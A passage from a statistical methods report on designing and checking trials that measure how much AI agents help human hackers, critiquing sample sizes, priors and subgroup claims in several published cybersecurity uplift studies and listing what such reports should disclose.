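The third is closest to a hacking trial. Four AI models attempted 165 tool-use tasks, each about ten times per setting. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, which a standard binomial model handles badly. Luettgau and colleagues instead used a beta-binomial model, which lets each task's success rate vary around its predicted value, and it predicted the data better. Researchers who run an agent several times per target should expect the same pattern and also use a beta-binomial model.

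One risk of using the framework in a small trial comes from its priors. In the first demonstration, the half-normal prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which makes differences of more than about 5 points unlikely. The two domains differed by 37 points, and about 8,000 answers were enough data to override the prior. Five targets with seven attempts per condition would not be enough. With that scale for τ, the five interactions in the earlier example, which ranged from −10 to +40, would all be estimated at about +12. Luettgau and colleagues call these priors mildly informative, but that is true only for large datasets.

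The rule Luettgau and colleagues use to compare two systems can also mislead. They call the systems different if their 95% intervals do not overlap, and equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose 5 of 10 teams and 40 of 100 agent runs succeed. The intervals are roughly 24% to 76% and 31% to 50%, so the team and the agent are equivalent under this rule, although the true synergy could be anywhere from about −22 to +42 percentage points. Longjohn and colleagues warn against the related error of treating overlapping 95% intervals as evidence of no difference. It is safer to calculate the posterior for the difference and compare it with a margin chosen beforehand.

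*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a later use of the framework, to check whether ending an AI evaluation early changes its conclusions. The check compares full runs of 2,000 trials with the same runs cut off where a stopping rule would have ended them, then pools the comparisons so that shrinkage can settle those that were inconclusive on their own. Conclusions reached this way depend partly on the other evaluations, so the assumption that the evaluations are exchangeable needs the same scrutiny here.

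The summary on the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page suggests that hierarchical models could eventually predict the results of human uplift studies from automated benchmarks, but none of the three demonstrations involved human participants. Such predictions would require many targets with both agent-alone and team results, which small trials lack.

### Separating solo from joint ability

The model at the start of this section gives each operator one skill, which applies with or without the agent, but a strong hacker might work poorly with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested for this by modeling each person with two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty.

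The data came from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. Access to GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23 points. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but this report calls them uplift because they come from comparing people with AI to people without it. People with high solo ability still did best overall, while those with low solo ability gained the most.

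Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a statistical model with two abilities predicted the data much better than a model with one (by 50.9, standard error 10.2, on the same kind of scale that Hong and colleagues used). The ability to reason about what others know and think predicted joint performance but not solo performance. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which Riedl and Rosas take as evidence that the gain was more than copying. That argument is weaker than it looks, because people sometimes correct their own mistakes on a second attempt, and an AI that failed a question alone might have solved it with a different prompt.

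They also tested whether some people gained more on hard questions than their general joint ability predicted, and found no sign of it. The test had 80% power to detect a departure as small as 16% of the main effect. If the same holds in hacking, researchers could leave out the separate terms for each combination of operator and target, which a small trial could not estimate anyway.

The rest of the design would be hard to copy in a hacking trial. If each operator works in only one condition, solo and joint ability cannot be separated. If 40 operators instead each attack five targets alone and five with the agent, the two can be compared, but only roughly, because five attempts measure skill poorly. Under the variances assumed earlier, the correlation between an operator's solo and joint averages would be about 0.56 if the two abilities were identical, and about 0.33 if their true correlation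 were 0.6. Each estimate has a standard error between 0.11 and 0.14, so even 400 sessions would often be too few to tell these cases apart. Placing the agent on the same ability scale is also a problem, because AI benchmark data often look unlike the human test data that item response theory usually handles, as Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*

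### Planning for the width of the interval

Power is an odd target for researchers who intend to report a posterior. They can instead plan for how wide the interval will be. The width depends on the success rates and the number of attempts, and only indirectly on the size of the interaction, so they don't have to guess that size in advance.

In the 40-operator trial, the expected 95% interval is about 59 points wide for uplift and 73 for the additive interaction. Narrowing the interval to 30 points takes 77 attempts per condition for uplift, 82 for synergy, 118 for the additive interaction and 74 for the excess over independent attempts. The same contrasts needed between 40 and about 8,500 attempts per condition in the power calculation.

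These interval widths seem to require less data because they answer an easier question. An interval 30 points wide around a true excess of 2 points runs from about −13 to +17. That is too wide to show whether cooperation helps, but it rules out a gain above about 17 points or a loss above about 13, which is enough for some decisions. With the variances used before and 20 operators per condition, the interval for the average uplift across similar targets is 98 points wide with one target, 50 with five and 35 with 16.

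Those widths treat τ as known and ignore the priors. For an accurate plan, researchers can reuse the simulation recipe from the section on counting operators, with two changes. They draw new true success rates for each simulated trial from the range they find plausible, and they fit the hierarchical model and record the width of its interval instead of a p-value. The average width over the simulated trials is the expected width. Researchers can also record how often the interval is wider than they can accept, since half of all trials may exceed the average.

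A tight prior in the planned analysis makes any design look more precise. With 20 operators per condition and five targets, a Normal(0, 20) prior on the average uplift narrows the expected interval from 50 points to 42 without any additional attempts. Running the simulation with a nearly flat prior too shows how much of the precision will come from the trial itself.

Researchers can also stop collecting data when the credible intervals reach a width fixed in advance, as *Don't Pass@k*, a 2025 framework for evaluating language models, recommends. Stopping at a set width does not select for large effects the way stopping at significance does. When outcomes are successes or failures, however, the width depends on the results. With a flat prior, seven failures in seven attempts give an interval about 37 percentage points wide for the success rate, while three successes in seven give one about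 60 points wide. A rule based on width alone would therefore stop early after an unlucky run of failures, so the plan should also set a minimum number of attempts per condition on each target.

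## Checking published claims about who gains from AI

Some publications report that AI helps novice hackers most, and others that it helps the best hackers most. Both claims are about a difference in uplift between groups, which small trials estimate poorly. Authors often publish each group's uplift without the uncertainty of the difference, but readers can usually estimate that uncertainty from the published figures.

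### A check in five steps

1. **Find the contrast.** Write the claim as a subtraction. "AI helps novices most" means the uplift among novices minus the uplift among experts. The word "uplift" alone is not enough: *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main term because it specifies neither the study design, nor the quantity being estimated, nor the direction of the effect. Also check whether the researchers assigned AI at random or the participants chose it.

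2. **Count the operators and targets in each cell.** A cell is one skill group in one condition. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one person who used an AI agent with 29 people who had entered the same contest the year before. One person can document in detail what learning with an agent is like, but cannot show how much such learners differ. Even if that person had beaten all 29, a two-sided test based on ranks could not give a p-value below 0.067, because one of 30 equally skilled people has to come first.

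3. **Work out the standard error of the difference.** If the authors give a standard error for each uplift, square the two, add them and take the square root. If they give only success rates and group sizes, add up p(1−p)/n over the four cells and take the square root. If they give only an estimate and its p-value, convert the p-value to a number of standard errors (0.03 is about 2.2) and divide the estimate by it.

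4. **Choose a plausible true difference from evidence outside the study.** Without better evidence, half the average uplift in similar studies is a reasonable start, following Gelman's default for interactions.

5. **Divide the plausible difference by the standard error.** The table in the section on exaggerated effects converts the result into power, exaggeration and the risk of a wrong sign.

### Novices and technical participants in the RAND trial

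Aguirre and colleagues' trial is the easiest to check because they assigned AI access at random. They gave half of their 157 participants AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked on attack chains, sequences of linked challenges that make up a complete break-in. On the easiest chain, the uplift was 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, so the contrast to check is the 13-point gap between them.

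RAND's summary of the trial gives neither the cell sizes nor a standard error, so the standard error has to be estimated. If the participants were split evenly into four cells of about 39 people, and about a quarter of each cell finished the chain, the standard error of the 13-point gap is √(4 × 0.25 × 0.75/39), or about 14 points. The gap is then less than one standard error from zero, and its 95% interval runs from about −14 to +40 points. On the same assumptions, the novices' uplift is 1.8 standard errors from zero, which fits the finding that most uplift estimates were not significant.

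The trial's own estimate of 13 points is a poor guide to the true difference, but outside evidence suggests a similar figure. Riedl and Weidmann measured 23 to 29 points on reasoning problems, and half of that is 12 to 15. The table also shows a smaller difference, equal to half the trial's average uplift, and a larger one.

| True difference in uplift | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign, among significant estimates | People needed for 80% power |
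|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 7% | 5.5 | 12% | about 6,500 |
| 13 points | 16% | 2.6 | 1% | about 1,400 |
| 26 points | 47% | 1.5 | almost none | about 350 |

The comparison is still underpowered under other assumptions. If only 10% of each cell finished, the standard error falls to about 10 points and the power to detect a 13-point difference rises to 27%. If each participant attempted only one of the three chains, so each cell had about 13 people, the standard error is 24 points and power is 8%.

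The result also comes from a single target. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, so those could not show a difference between the groups. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, a gain that Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. Counting only finished chains misses much of it.

The trial's speed results are even weaker. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. If a quarter of each cell finished, each figure is based on about ten people with AI and ten without. Random assignment doesn't prevent bias here, because the comparison includes only people who finished, and AI may have helped some finish who would otherwise have failed. If those people were slow, the figures understate how much AI speeds up a given person.

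Refusals could also have affected the gap between the groups. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of the errors caused by an assistant's safety restrictions appeared in the logs of people with little AI experience. If novices in the RAND trial also had more requests refused, the measured difference partly reflects the models' safeguards and would change with a less restricted model.

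Aguirre and colleagues describe their result as "limited evidence of higher uplift among novices", which is about as much as it supports. Given the calculation, there is little reason to repeat the uplifts of 18 for novices and 5 for technical people as separate facts.

### Ranked teams in the NeuroGrid contest

*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published in March 2026 by the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, presents results from a much larger group. It covers 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest in November 2025 with 36 challenges.

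Hack The Box reports that the AI teams' advantage in solve rate shrank from 3.2 times the human-only rate across all teams to 2.84 times in the top quarter, 2.3 times in the top tenth and 1.69 times in the top 5%. Their speed advantage grew from 1.4 times across all teams to 4.1 times in the top 5%. Hack The Box concludes that elite teams with AI are "Much Faster, Not Much More Capable", and recommends a different AI strategy for each career stage.

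The main problem with Hack The Box's contest is self-selection, not sampling error. About 73% of AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of human-only teams, and that 27-point difference is about six standard errors from zero. Hack The Box calls the contest a controlled comparison, but the teams chose their own condition, and a team that arrives with a working AI agent probably differs in skill and motivation from one that doesn't. A larger contest would estimate the combined effect of AI and self-selection more precisely, but it would not separate the two.

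Comparing teams of the same rank doesn't solve this, because rank is a result of the contest. A mediocre team with an excellent agent can finish in the top 5%, so the elite AI teams might not have been elite without AI. To measure how AI's effect depends on skill, the organisers would have had to measure skill before the contest. The career stages also lack separate data. The "early career" figure of 3.2 is the average for all teams, including the elite.

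The top 5% is also very small, with six AI teams and 48 human-only teams if Hack The Box ranked the AI teams separately. If teams typically differ in speed by a factor of two, chance differences between teams alone give the 4.1-fold speed advantage a 95% interval of roughly 2.3 to 7.4.

The speed advantage may also have grown with rank because of how Hack The Box measured it, which was to compare median times among the teams that solved each challenge. AI teams solved more challenges, so their solvers probably included weaker and slower teams, while only the strongest human-only teams solved the harder challenges. This would understate AI's speed-up across all teams. The distortion would be smaller in the top 5%, where most teams on both sides solve many challenges. The measured advantage could therefore grow with rank even if AI sped up every team by the same factor.

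Whether the advantage in solve rate shrinks depends on the scale used to measure it. Hack The Box publishes solve rates for its two easiest difficulty levels, and the two scales rank the advantage at those levels in opposite orders.

| Challenges | AI teams | Human-only teams | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 2.2 | 23.5 points |
| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | 3.4 | 14.2 points |

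The same reversal probably affects rank. Among teams with at least one solve, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams 16%. Counting the teams that solved nothing lowers these to about 20% and 7%, a gap of 12 points. In the top 5%, where the ratio of AI to human-only solve rates is 1.69, the gap would be smaller than 12 points only if human-only teams solved less than about 18% of the challenges. That is barely above the 16% average for all human-only teams with a solve, so the AI teams' advantage in percentage points almost certainly grows with rank.

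Those rates also give an overall ratio of about 2.7 rather than 3.2. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged the ratios so that popular challenges would not dominate. But a challenge that very few human-only teams solved can have a huge ratio that pulls up the average. Both calculations are legitimate, but readers who want to know how many more challenges an AI team solved need the ratio of the averages.

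Press coverage changed the claim further. According to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the study found weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. Hack The Box's own figures suggest the opposite, and the company attributes the high overall ratio mainly to lower-ranked teams. It does warn that beginners may solve more with AI without learning more, but the contest did not measure learning. SecurityBrief also reports that AI teams completed up to 1.4 times more tasks in the same time, but in Hack The Box's analysis 1.4 is the ratio of median solve times, and the ratio of solve rates is 3.2.

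### Forty-one contestants and three experts

Tang and colleagues conclude from their contest at William & Mary that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Because all 41 participants had the AI assistant, the study compares people with different backgrounds and does not measure differences in uplift. Tang and colleagues do not claim that their results generalise statistically. They set out to describe how people work with an assistant, and their coding of 2,299 chat messages is good evidence of that.

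The evidence for the conclusion about skill is a set of percentages reported without counts. Of the participants with low hacking expertise and high AI expertise, 64% reached intermediate or high scores and 91% solved several challenges. Of those with neither kind of expertise, 85% solved at most one. The first group's percentages would fit 11 people, but the published table of backgrounds implies a group of three, which cannot produce 64%. The table lists 19 participants with at least intermediate hacking expertise and 19 with at least intermediate AI expertise. The paper also states that only three people had the first without the second, so 16 had both and three had AI expertise alone. The two passages may use different cut-offs, but readers cannot tell how many people the finding rests on.

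Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by asking how many security challenges a person had solved with AI. Someone who has solved more than ten has practiced both hacking and using AI, so the score partly measures hacking skill, which AI expertise supposedly replaces.

Only three participants were experts at hacking. Even if all three had solved a given challenge, the 95% interval for experts' success rate would run from 29% to 100%.

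Tang and colleagues also recommend keeping a human in the loop, based partly on a test of what they call pair hacking. The strongest agent had failed five of the 17 challenges, so its developers tried those five again, watching the agent and stepping in when it got stuck. It solved two more, which raised its score from 4,900 points to 5,700. Because the developers revisited only failures, the score could not fall, and they did not give the agent another attempt without help for comparison. If the agent had a 20% chance of solving each of the five in another attempt, it would have solved two or more alone about 26% of the time. In the one case that Tang and colleagues describe in detail, the human did help, but one of the three interventions was to supply a file that a firewall had blocked, which would have been unnecessary in a better test environment.

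Another claim is that reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) favours human expertise. The contest had three such challenges. The 12 agent set-ups solved them in 6 of 36 cases, or 17%, against about 27% for human teams. But the agent average includes set-ups with a much weaker model, and the best agent solved two of the three, so comparing human teams with the best agent reverses the conclusion. Three challenges are too few to support either conclusion.

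### Reverse engineers with and without an assistant

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, ran a larger study of reverse engineering with a better design for comparing skill groups. They asked 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts to analyse the same two programs. Each person had an AI assistant for one program, chosen at random, and worked without it on the other. Two researchers scored the written explanations from 0 to 8, and Basque and colleagues calculated an "understanding rate" by dividing each score by the minutes taken.

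Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with the assistant and 0.04 without it, a gain of 98% (p = 0.03). The experts' gain was small and not significant. Basque and colleagues conclude that AI narrows the gap in expertise. They report no test of whether novices gained more than experts, so their conclusion relies on the comparison of significance described earlier.

Readers can approximate the missing test of whether novices and experts gained different amounts. The effect size for novices is 0.38, apparently measured as Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a result from one condition beats a result from the other, minus the probability that it loses. With 24 results per condition, the standard error of this effect is about 0.17. The expert group is the same size, so the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 0.24. Even if experts gained nothing, the difference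 would be 0.38, or 1.6 standard errors, and p would be about 0.11. If the true difference were half that, power would be about 13%, and statistically significant estimates would average three times the true difference.

Like Basque and colleagues' analysis, this approximation treats the results with and without AI as if they came from different people, although the same people worked under both conditions. A better analysis would subtract each person's rate without AI from their rate with it, then compare the 24 novices' gains with the 24 experts' gains. This tests the interaction directly and removes stable differences in speed between people. The standard error would probably fall, but two programs still provide little information about how the effect varies from one program to another.

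The published averages leave it unclear whether novices understood more or only finished sooner. The paper gives 3.12 as the novices' average score without AI, but their average over all results, with and without AI, is also about 3.12. The experts' two averages match in the same way. This is probably because the averages described as "without AI" cover both conditions, though AI may instead have left scores unchanged and made novices faster. The paper also gives two rates for novices without AI, 0.06 and 0.04. The first is close to the average of 0.04 and 0.07, so it may cover both conditions too.

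Basque and colleagues also write that novices with AI matched experts, but they base this on a test that found no significant difference, which does not show that the groups are equal. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, avoids that mistake with a non-inferiority test. This is similar to an equivalence test, but it checks only whether the data rule out one group being worse than another by more than a stated margin, in this case one point out of seven.

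Doria and colleagues ran nine AI models alone on the same two programs, five times each. Three of them (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) passed the test against the best human participants on both programs. This adds the agent-alone condition that the first study lacked, but readers still cannot calculate synergy from the two studies, because the people had used assistants such as GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025, while the agents ran on much newer models. The scoring also differed. Two researchers scored the first study, while an AI model, checked against the researchers' scores, scored the second. The five runs used a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, so they show how consistent each model was on these two programs but not how it would do on others.

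Here too, a summary for a wider audience changed a result. EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the first study, reported that false suggestions from AI misled participants in about 20% of sessions. In the paper, 20 of the 96 written explanations contained an error about what the program did, but half of those 20 came from people without AI. Basque and colleagues traced only three of the errors to a vulnerability that the assistant had invented.

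### What a report should disclose

Most of the uncertainty in these checks comes from figures that the researchers had but did not publish. If each operator makes one attempt, the number of operators and the number of successes in each cell are enough to calculate all five steps. With two skill groups and two conditions, that is eight numbers per target. For the easiest attack chain in the RAND trial, those eight numbers would replace every assumption about its standard error.

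A report on who gains from AI should include the following:

- **The planned comparison.** State the contrast and the scale, whether points or ratios, and which subgroup comparisons came before the data. For a ratio, give both rates and say whether it is a ratio of averages or an average of ratios.
- **How operators came to have the agent.** Say whether the researchers assigned it or the operators chose it, and how many people dropped out of each condition. Basque and colleagues report that they excluded three of 51 participants and why, which is good practice.
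- **How and when skill was measured.** A test before the trial is best. Rank in the trial itself is not a measure of prior skill.
- **Successes and attempts for every cell and target.** Include the targets that everyone failed or solved. Percentages for small groups need their counts.
- **The estimated difference in uplift, with its interval.** Print it even when it is not significant. If operators work under both conditions, also give the standard deviation of their individual gains in each skill group, because outsiders cannot recover it from the averages.
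- **The agent and its limits.** Give the model version, the dates, the tools and the spending limit, the number of refusals in each skill group, and the agent's success rate when it works alone.
- **Individual results, where privacy allows.** *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording participants' individual characteristics as fully as ethics rules permit, so that researchers can learn how different people interact with AI.

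Privacy limits the last item. Basque and colleagues do not share individual data, even on request, but offer aggregated data such as the total number of clicks. In a field with few experts, colleagues might recognise a person from their years of experience and employer. A table of each person's skill group and two scores, with the rows in random order, would reveal much less and still let someone else run the missing interaction test. If a cell has only three people, even that table may identify someone, so the researchers can publish the estimated difference and its standard error instead.
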